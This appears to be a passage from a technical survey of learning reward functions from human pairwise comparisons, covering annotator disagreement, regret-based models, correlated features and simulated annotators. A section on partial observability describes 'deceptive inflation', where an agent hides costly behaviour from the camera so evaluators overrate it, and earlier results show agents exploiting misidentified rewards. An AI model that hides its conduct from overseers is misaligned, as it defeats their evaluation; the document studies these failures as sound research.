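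Choosing better questions also helps. If a third trajectory's reward lies halfway between those of the first two, the learner can ask 50 questions about each half of the gap and add the two estimates, which lowers the standard error from 1.2 to about 0.76. This works only if log-odds add across the two halves. In practice, learners rarely repeat a question and instead combine answers about many pairs through shared features. They still learn little about the size of a gap from pairs on which everyone agrees.

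### Annotators who want different things

Most datasets combine answers from many people. Suppose that two equally large groups compare A with B. A's utility is 4 higher than B's for one group and 2 lower for the other, so the average difference is +1. With β = 1, the first group chooses A 98.2 percent of the time and the second 11.9 percent. The pooled rate is 55 percent, from which a learner infers a difference of only 0.20. The strength of the first group's preference has little effect on the pooled rate because a group's choice rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

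If the first group makes up 40 percent of annotators instead of half, even the sign of the learned difference is wrong. The average difference is still positive, at +0.4, but A wins only 46 percent of the pooled comparisons, so the learner infers that B is better. More annotators would only increase its confidence in that error.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a college admissions chatbot that learns from students' comparisons whether to mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave out information that matters greatly to the low-income minority.

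Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is answering. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair equally common, the fitted model ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats each of the others. This corresponds to a voting rule, and as in an election held under that rule, annotators may be able to get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences.

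Under a mild technical condition, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent between options and follow the same distribution for every option. Otherwise the two rankings can disagree, even when a majority prefers the option with the higher average utility in every pair.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no other way of analysing the comparisons can solve the problem in general. Suppose that annotators never make mistakes, 60 percent of them prefer B by one unit, and 40 percent prefer A. B has the higher average utility if that 40 percent prefer A by one unit, but A has the higher average if they prefer it by ten. The annotators give the same answers in both cases, so no analysis of those answers can determine which option has the higher average utility.

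They then tested a real mixture of aims, using comparisons of chatbot replies in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They measured how often a reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots. A model trained on the helpfulness comparisons did so 52 percent of the time, one trained on the harmlessness comparisons 4 percent, and one trained on both 25 percent. The researchers also trained a model to predict a range of possible utilities for each reply. Scoring replies by the low end of that range reduced the rate to 13 percent but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. This is a useful safeguard, but it gives cautious scores wherever annotators disagree and does not recover their average utility.

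### Extra evidence about mixed groups

One remedy is to ask each person the same question several times. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed per person grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the learner must detect. Halving Δ therefore adds only a fixed number of repeats. The most obvious method estimates each person's utilities within their known limits and averages them, but with that method halving Δ quadruples the number of repeats needed.

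These results assume that β is known and the same for everyone, and that repeated answers are independent. A person who remembers their first answer and repeats it provides no new information. Existing datasets also often contain few answers per person. Aiyer and Shao cite one with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users of LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

Response times may make repeats unnecessary. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for either option accumulates with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold. The choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry model, but a larger difference in utility also leads to a faster decision. In the example with two equal groups, the group with a difference of 4 would decide in about 37 percent less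 time, on average, than the group with a difference of 2. Echenique and colleagues prove that weighting each answer according to its response time recovers the average utility difference, even from anonymous people who answer only once.

The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so nobody is slow merely because they are careful. In tests on simulated data and on choices between rewards at different times, the method avoided the persistent error of estimates based on choices alone. It would be harder to apply to comparisons of trajectories, because people spend much of the response time watching the clips.

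Rankings of three or more options also provide extra information. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that pairwise answers cannot identify the distribution of annotators' preferences and that such rankings are necessary. Stronger assumptions may make pairs more useful. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) assumes exactly two types of user, each following a Bradley–Terry model, and examines when the choice rates determine both sets of scores in all but a negligible set of cases. With five options, the ten choice rates give enough equations for the nine unknowns, which are four score differences for each type and the share of users who belong to one type. However, a real group of annotators may not divide into two types.

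### When no single reward fits

Pooled answers usually violate the rule that log-odds add up. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* states the rule as a test on loops, in which the log-odds from A to B, B to C and C back to A must sum to zero. If annotators choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 0.731, the sum is 3 and no reward function can reproduce the answers.

A program will fit a reward even when no reward matches the real choice rates exactly. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the fitted reward is the one whose predicted choice rates are closest to the real ones. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra cross-entropy loss from using the wrong probabilities, and weight each pair by how often it appears in the data. The fitted reward therefore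 depends on which pairs the designer asks about, and how often, as well as on the annotators' preferences.

If all three pairs in the loop above are equally common, the paths get equal rewards. If nobody is asked to compare A and C, the learner fits the other two pairs perfectly and puts A two units above C, although people prefer C. If the missing pair is A and B instead, the learner puts B two units above A, although people prefer A. In either case, the designer cannot tell from the data that anything is wrong.

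A perfect fit doesn't show that the reward reflects what anyone wants, either. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if a designer draws every winner from one source and every loser independently from another, a Bradley–Terry reward always fits exactly. An option's reward is then the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the winners' source and its probability under the losers'. Similarly, *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that a consistent habit, such as choosing the more familiar format without thinking, can pass the loop test and still rank the options differently from how people would on reflection.

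### Features that occur together

Even if all annotators agree and never make mistakes, the available trajectories may not show which features determine their preferences. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue. A reward for picking up red boxes then fits the answers as well as a reward for picking up large ones. More comparisons of the same kind won't distinguish the two rewards, but comparing a large blue box with a small red one would.

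Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how much harm such correlations can do. They used three simulated tasks: reaching a target with an arm, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching a patient's itch. A program answered 52,326 comparisons for each task according to the true reward. The researchers fitted a neural reward function to the answers, trained an agent on it, and compared this agent with one trained on the true reward:

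| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward functions gave higher scores to the bad agents than to the good ones, so the training algorithm did not cause the failures. In the feeding task, nearly all the example trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of a shorter distance, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the examples, and the agent folded its arm and spun.

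The data were less varied than the number of comparisons suggests. That number is exactly how many pairs 324 trajectories can form, so the network probably saw only a few hundred different attempts. The test comparisons came from 60 other trajectories, apparently produced in the same way, so the high accuracy is little evidence of how the network would score spinning or a spoon behind the head.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of the joints, greatly improved the reaching agent. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the reward function needs. Noisy answers, including those generated by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, made the learned policies much worse, although accuracy on new comparisons stayed as high as with error-free answers. This result is consistent with the theorem that noise is informative,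 because the theorem assumes exact choice frequencies for every possible pair of clips and so guarantees little about learning from a few hundred trajectories.

Tien and colleagues collected all the comparisons before training the agent. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, annotators would soon have seen the spinning arm and could have ranked it lower. The results therefore show a problem with fixed datasets more than with comparisons in general.

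### Asking for reasons

Hwang and colleagues try to separate correlated features by asking annotators why they prefer a trajectory. A language model converts the reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a vector. A second network represents each trajectory as a vector of the same dimension, which the method splits into components parallel and perpendicular to the reason's vector. Training fits the rewards from the parallel components to the annotator's choice, using the usual logistic formula. The stricter of two versions also pushes the rewards from the perpendicular components to be equal for both trajectories.

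The main test used simulated tasks in which a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, and the researchers then swapped the colours. On the task of picking up the cube, with camera images as input, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward got only 17 percent of comparisons right after the swap, so it had mostly learned colour. The stricter version, trained on this task and a pushing task, got 71 percent right.

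Training on four tasks together raised the method's accuracy with reasons to 96 percent. But the larger cube was red in two of these tasks and blue in the other two, so the combined answers already contained evidence against colour as the explanation for the choices, and training on all four without reasons also raised accuracy, to 53 percent. The advantage of using reasons was smaller when the network received numerical descriptions of the scene instead of images. In that setting, with four tasks, accuracy on picking up the cube was 77 percent with reasons and 71 percent without them, while accuracy on pulling the cube was slightly lower with reasons than without.

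Annotators may not have to explain every answer. In a version with two tasks and numerical descriptions, a reward trained with reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons reached 78 percent accuracy on picking up the cube, compared with 54 percent for an ordinary reward trained on that task alone. But a program wrote all the reasons, and in the cube tasks it always named the feature that determined the answer. People may give incomplete or mistaken reasons, and the method would then tie the reward to the features they mentioned.

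## Whether people compare trajectories the way the model says

The results about unlimited data assume that people answer as the Boltzmann model describes. For clips, the model assumes that people compare partial returns and that their mistakes follow the logistic curve with the same β for every question. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. Someone might add up the rewards correctly but still press the wrong key one time in ten. Someone else might judge something other than partial return but make mistakes that follow the logistic curve.

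### Judging the decisions in a clip

Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches its goal, which is five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either. Most people would surely choose the clip in which the robot approaches the goal.

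Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use a similar pair to argue that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best available ones:

regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

V\*(s) is the highest expected return the agent can get from state s, and Q\*(s, a), as before, is the highest it can get if it first takes action a. The sum runs over the steps of the clip. An optimal action adds nothing to the regret, and any other action adds a positive amount. The probability of choosing clip 1 is the logistic function applied to the difference in regret, clip 2's minus clip 1's.

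If nothing is random, the sum simplifies to V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end)). This is the best return available at the start, minus what the agent collected and the most it can still collect. The robot's best return at the start is −5. Two steps towards the goal leave it three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps in the other direction leave it seven steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With β = 1, the regret model gives the first clip a 0.982 probability of being preferred.

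The two models agree about complete trajectories from the same start if nothing is random, because no future rewards are left to count. If path A is the best way across the room, paths A, B and C have regrets of 0, 1 and 2, which differ by as much as their returns do. The models disagree about clips and about trajectories that involve luck. In the earlier example of a risky shortcut, a lucky traveller gets the same return as one who takes the safe route, but choosing the shortcut has a regret of 50.5 however it turns out.

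Answers based on regret can also contain information that answers based on partial return lack. Suppose a gamble wins a prize half the time and otherwise loses 10 points, while declining it earns nothing. An error-free annotator who judges by partial return ranks winning above declining and declining above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so the learner can't tell whether the gamble is worth taking. An annotator who judges by regret prefers both gambling clips to the declining clip if the prize is 11, and prefers the declining clip if it is 9.

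Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of answers based on regret will always identify the optimal policies, whether or not the answers contain mistakes. But the annotator has to know which decisions are optimal, which is a lot to assume in tasks where people want a machine's help because they don't know what to do.

### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants watched a delivery van on a grid of 10 by 10 cells. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, which also ended the episode. Each move subtracted 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Some cells held a coin, which added 1 point, or a roadblock, which subtracted 1. The researchers taught participants these values as sums of money, let them drive the van,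 and then asked each of them to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained.

Because the researchers had taught participants the reward, they could calculate each clip's partial return and regret and see which predicted the answers better. They fitted a separate scale for each model, equivalent to β. The average cross-entropy loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people also tended to choose the clip that left the van in a better position relative to where it started.

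This is good evidence that people consider more than the rewards inside a clip, but weaker evidence that regret describes what they do consider. Neither model predicts individual answers well, even allowing for the unavoidable part of the loss. A loss of 0.57 means that the regret model gave people's actual answers a typical probability of about 57 percent, compared with 54 percent for partial return. The unavoidable part arises because participants could also answer "same", and such an answer has a loss of at least 0.69 under either model.

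The researchers then used each model to learn a reward from the answers. With sets of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model's average return was nearly always higher. These results include a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected solely to improve the partial return model's results. Without this batch, the partial return model led to driving worse than random.

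The van's moves had no random outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show whether people forgive bad luck. Participants had also practised driving the van to make money, which may have encouraged them to think about where it was heading. Someone watching an unfamiliar robot might find that harder.

### When a learner mistakes regret for reward

If people do judge by regret, it is puzzling that systems built on partial return work so well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. The regret and partial-return models both add up a function over the steps of each clip and apply the logistic function to the difference between the two sums. A program that assumes partial return but is trained on regret-based answers therefore learns the negative of each step's regret, called the optimal advantage,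 and the designer mistakes it for a reward.

For the robot five steps from its goal, the true reward is −1 for every step. The advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. An agent that maximises the total advantage still goes straight to the goal. In general, such an agent acts optimally, because the best action in every state has an advantage of zero and all other actions have a negative one. The agent may learn faster, since it receives the penalty for a bad decision immediately.

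A learned advantage contains errors, however, and comparisons of equally long clips can't reveal a constant added to every step. Suppose the learned function is too high by 1.5 everywhere. A step towards the goal then earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5, so the robot gains a point each time it steps forward and back and never has a reason to finish. If the function is too low, an agent may instead end an episode that it should continue.

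In 2023 Knox and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,080 simulated runs on 90 small grids. They compared agents that maximised the total advantage with agents that took the action with the highest advantage in each state, a choice that an added constant can't affect. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which agent did better from whether an agent could earn a positive total by going round in a loop. Letting clips continue past the end of an episode, with zero reward for the extra steps, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

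All the answers in these simulations followed the regret model, so the results only describe what would happen if people's answers did too. But the Atari agents of Ibarz and colleagues had a similar problem with real human feedback. They got stuck after annotators rewarded promising movements.

The advantage also depends on the environment. If someone later blocks the direct route to the goal, a step along that route still has a learned advantage of zero, although the step is now a mistake. An agent with a true reward function could work out the new best route.

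### What the annotator expects to happen next

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, agree that people consider what they expect to happen after a clip ends, but object that these expectations may be wrong. In their model, an annotator judges a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is its partial return plus V(end), the annotator's own estimate of the return that will follow.

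Their main example is a grid that an annotator wrongly believes to wrap around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. Suppose that the robot's two steps away from the goal take it to the left wall, and that the annotator thinks one more step would bring it out at the goal. With β = 1, the models give these predictions:

| Model | Score, towards the goal | Score, away from it | Probability of choosing "towards" |
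|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | 0.500 |
| Regret, with its sign reversed | 0 | −4 | 0.982 |
| Bootstrapped return, correct beliefs | −5 | −9 | 0.982 |
| Bootstrapped return, grid believed to wrap | −5 | −3 | 0.119 |

The mistaken annotator usually chooses the clip in which the robot walks away. A learner that assumes regret, and whose model of the environment includes the solid wall, can fit this choice only with a large reward on the left. A learner that assumes partial return makes a similar error. But if the learner estimates r and V together, it can attribute the choice to the annotator's expectations. Comparing clips that end in the same place isolates the reward, because V counts only where a clip ends, while a reward counts whenever the robot passes through a place.

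Marklund and Van Roy tested their method on two simulated people who had the same goal, though only one believed that the grid wrapped around. The method recovered the same reward from both. On a grid of just 25 cells, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when all the clips ended in the same place.

The method also works if people judge by partial return, which is the special case where V is zero everywhere. Like the other two, it fails if people judge by regret and have false beliefs about the environment.

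This study had no human participants. Marklund and Van Roy cite Christiano and colleagues' finding that learned rewards anticipate later ones as a sign that people look ahead. That is poor support, because the answers behind the finding came from a program that compared partial returns. The delivery experiment is better evidence. Nothing in that experiment is random, and in such settings regret and bootstrapped return make identical predictions about two clips that start in the same place, provided the annotator correctly estimates the best return still available. Evidence for regret over partial return can therefore support bootstrapped return as well. When outcomes are random, the two models can disagree, because good luck raises a clip's bootstrapped return but does not change its regret.

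*SP3O* (2026) proposes an alternative model that falls between partial return and regret. The model assumes that annotators can predict what the agent's current policy would do next, which they might learn from watching the clips, but not what the best policy would do.

### Errors that depend on the question

The assumption of a single β is also doubtful. The small study of seven people described earlier suggests that β differs between comparisons and demonstrations. It presumably differs between people too, but this is hard to measure, because when two annotators disagree, as those of Sugiyama and colleagues often did, the cause could be carelessness, different tastes or both.

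*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* argues that β also varies from question to question, because people have limited attention and some differences take more effort to notice. In its model, the log-odds of a choice are η + βΔ. Here Δ is the difference in value the person would see after careful thought, β is larger when that difference is easier to notice, and η reflects a habit, such as favouring the first option.

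People may split almost evenly because the options are nearly equal, or because one is much worse in a way that is hard to see, such as a fluent answer with a subtle mistake. If Δ is 4 and β is 0.1, people choose the better option about 60 percent of the time, just as they would if Δ were 0.4 and β were 1. A learner that assumes β = 1 would therefore infer a Δ of 0.4 when it is actually 4. When the log-odds are small, the number of judgments needed to tell which option is better grows with 1/β², so a β one tenth as large requires about a hundred times as many judgments.

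This account is plausible, but choice frequencies alone can't confirm it, because the model can reproduce any set of frequencies from any rewards, given suitable habits η.

### Preferences that go round in circles

If β varies between questions, the log-odds of choosing A over B and B over C generally no longer sum to the log-odds of choosing A over C. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* tests this on 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes between 32 chatbots. It splits the log-odds into a part that one score per chatbot can reproduce and a cyclic part that such scores cannot. The cyclic part made up 4.2 percent of the total squared log-odds, compared with the 2.5 percent expected from chance alone (p = 0.008).

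The violation is therefore probably real, but it is small. After allowing for chance, the best single set of scores lost about 0.0013 bits per comparison. The votes also came from many people asking different questions, and pooling them can produce loops even if every voter is consistent. Comparisons of trajectories might violate the rule more or less than these votes do.

Log-odds can fail to add up even when majority preferences don't form a cycle. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) notes that a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, arises only when the cyclic part of the log-odds dominates the additive part. According to Raheja and Pochhi, people's preferences form cycles when different attributes decide different comparisons. Someone might choose robot path A over B because it is faster, B over C because it is smoother, and C over A because it keeps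 further from the furniture.

The evidence about language models is stronger. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C at a rate no lower than the higher of those two. The logit and probit both satisfy this condition, but the language models violated it on every dataset. When asked whom to sacrifice in a moral dilemma, gpt-oss-20b chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but when the choice was between the athlete and the old woman, it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman. This matters for systems that use language models as annotators, but it isn't evidence about people.

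A model can represent such preferences by scoring pairs instead of single options. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, in which the score of A against B must be the negative of the score of B against A but doesn't have to be a difference between two rewards. The agent then has no single number to maximise. Raheja and Pochhi describe an alternative that treats training as a game between two players.

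### Annotators who see only part of the situation

So far the annotators have seen everything that matters. Suppose the rug on path B is now out of the camera's view. The annotator sees the robot reach the goal with no detour and no rug, so B appears to have a return of 3 instead of 1, while A's return is still 2. With β = 1, the annotator now chooses B with probability 0.731, which was the probability of choosing A when the rug was visible. More comparisons from the same camera would only make the learner more certain of the wrong ranking.

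*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) gives the general condition for this kind of failure. A worse policy can look best only if it makes the evaluator overrate it by more than it loses in true return. Here B is 1 point worse than A, and the annotator overrates B by 2 points.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) discusses two problems that Leon Lang and colleagues identified in 2024. In deceptive inflation, the agent makes its behaviour look better than it is, for example when a robot crosses the rug only where nobody can see. In overjustification, the agent gives up some return to make good behaviour visible, for example by taking a longer route in front of the camera. Both can arise when the reward model is trained on the whole trajectory but the annotator saw only part of it.

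The proposed remedy is to model what the annotator believed. In the simplest case, this means training the reward model only on what the annotator saw. It could then learn the rug's penalty from clips in which the rug was visible, without also learning that hidden rug cells are harmless.

Annotators with a full view can still misjudge the consequences of what they see. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem and simulates the consequences before asking for feedback. In Marklund and Van Roy's terms, the misjudgement affects V, while a partial view affects the annotator's estimate of the rewards in the clip.

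The learner can have an incomplete view as well. A chatbot, for example, sees a user's messages but not what the user believes or wants. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that estimates the hidden state with an imperfect model of the environment. The paper proves a bound on the error in the learned reward, with separate terms for having too few comparisons and for the imperfect model. Collecting more comparisons reduces only the first term.

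### Simulated annotators with deliberate flaws

Testing a learning method on people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use programs that imitate human mistakes. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with six simulated annotators and four tasks, two with walking robots and two with robot arms. One annotator always chooses the clip with the higher partial return. The others each depart from this in one way:

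- **Noisy.** It chooses according to the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.
- **Mistaken.** It gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, however obvious the right one is.
- **Skipping.** It refuses to answer when neither clip is good enough.
- **Undecided.** It answers "equal" when the partial returns are close.
- **Short-sighted.** It gives each step 10 percent less weight than the step after it, so the end of the clip counts most.

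Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. Both learned fairly well from the error-free, skipping and undecided annotators but often did badly with the noisy and mistaken ones. On a task with a four-legged robot, annotators who skipped comparisons or answered "equal" produced better results than one who always chose the better clip.

Both methods probably did poorly because they had too few answers to average out the noisy annotator's mistakes. Those mistakes are exactly the kind that both methods assume, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much harm a wrong noise model does.

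If an annotator makes mistakes at the same rate in every pair, a logistic model can learn the order of the paths but not the relative sizes of the gaps between their returns. Suppose three paths have returns of 10, 1 and 0, and the annotator chooses the better path 90 percent of the time in every pair. A logistic model fitted to unlimited answers, with the three pairs equally common, puts the first path 1.6 units above the second and the second 1.6 units above the third, although the first gap in return is nine times as large as the second. The random-answer term that Christiano and colleagues added allows for such mistakes, but it can't recover the gaps, because the annotator's error rate doesn't depend on them.

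Lee and colleagues acknowledge that each flaw on its own may not match how people behave. All six annotators also judge clips by their rewards alone, so a method can do well on the benchmark and still fail with people who judge by regret or by what they expect to happen next. Researchers can use the benchmark to find methods that fail under a particular flaw, but not to learn which flaws people have.

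### The model as a convenient loss

Someone who accepts all this can still defend the usual method by treating the logistic formula as only a convenient loss function, which doesn't have to describe people as long as the learned reward puts better trajectories above worse ones. Some results support this view. Christiano and colleagues trained successful agents on answers from a program that never erred, and in the delivery experiment, partial return led to near-optimal driving given enough well-chosen comparisons.

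But the fit can get the order wrong even when most people choose the better option in every comparison. An example in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* uses three options with values of 2, 1 and 0, like the returns of paths A, B and C. Suppose B and C are easy to tell apart, but A is hard to tell from either. People choose A over B 60 percent of the time, A over C 60 percent, and B over C 88 percent. If the three pairs are equally common, the fitted rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the robot would take path B.

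The fit ranks B above A because it reproduces each path's overall win rate, and B wins 64 percent of its comparisons while A wins 60 percent. This is the Borda count again, but here the annotators don't disagree about anything. A learner that used only the majority answer for each pair would rank the paths correctly, though it would need enough answers about each pair to identify the majority reliably.

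Learning the right order isn't always enough, either. In the gamble, the outcomes rank the same way whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the best decision changes. If people judge by regret, they rank clips by the quality of the decisions, so a program that reproduces their ranking perfectly still hasn't learned the reward. The defence is most convincing when outcomes are predictable, all the comparisons are about equally easy, and the agent will work in the environment where the annotators judged it.

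### Training people to fit the model

Another reply is that designers can change how annotators compare trajectories instead of changing the model. Christiano and colleagues tried this informally when they told contractors to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested the idea with the delivery grid in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). They tried to move some participants towards partial return and others towards regret, and compared both groups with a control group.

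In one experiment, they displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it. This is impossible in practice, because it requires the reward that the learner is trying to find. In two others, they taught people to calculate one of these quantities, and then asked about either the same task or a new one with a spaceship. In a fourth, they changed only the question. The neutral version asked which path people preferred, and the alternatives asked which had "better immediate outcomes" or "reflects better decision-making". The results were as follows:

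| Intervention | People per group | Aimed at partial return | Aimed at regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39–43 | Closer fit, better rewards | Closer fit, better rewards |
| Training, same task | 10 | Closer fit, worse rewards | Closer fit, better rewards |
| Training, new task | 10 | Closer fit, better rewards | No closer fit, better rewards |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Slightly closer fit, better rewards | No significant change in fit, better rewards |

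"Fit" here means how well the intended model predicted the answers, and "rewards" means how often the learned reward led to near-optimal behaviour. People can clearly follow instructions about how to compare clips. But most of the groups were small, and the significance tests treat the answers as independent even though each person gave dozens, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

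The second row suggests that a closer fit between people's judgments and the learner's model does not always lead to better rewards. People trained to judge by partial return did so, yet a learner that assumed partial return learned worse rewards from their answers than from those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that partial return leaves out, such as the constant that determines whether an agent should finish or carry on.

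Training people to calculate regret didn't bring their answers closer to the regret model on the new task. The researchers suspect fatigue, since participants had to learn a difficult calculation and then a new set of rules. There was also less room for improvement, because the regret model already predicted untrained people's answers better than the partial return model predicted the answers of people trained to use partial return. That result supports the original delivery experiment, although it comes from an overlapping group of researchers and another simple grid.

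Another experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. Rewording the question to favour regret had no significant effect. The researchers also asked which path people would "prefer to start with", intending to draw attention to where the van ended up, but this wording moved answers significantly towards regret. Small changes in wording can therefore affect how people judge clips, but designers can't yet predict the effect reliably.

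In all these experiments, the researchers first taught participants the reward, so they could tell which model fitted each participant's answers. With real annotators, nobody knows the reward in advance. A designer could train them on a practice task with a known reward, but would have to assume that they judged the real task the same way.
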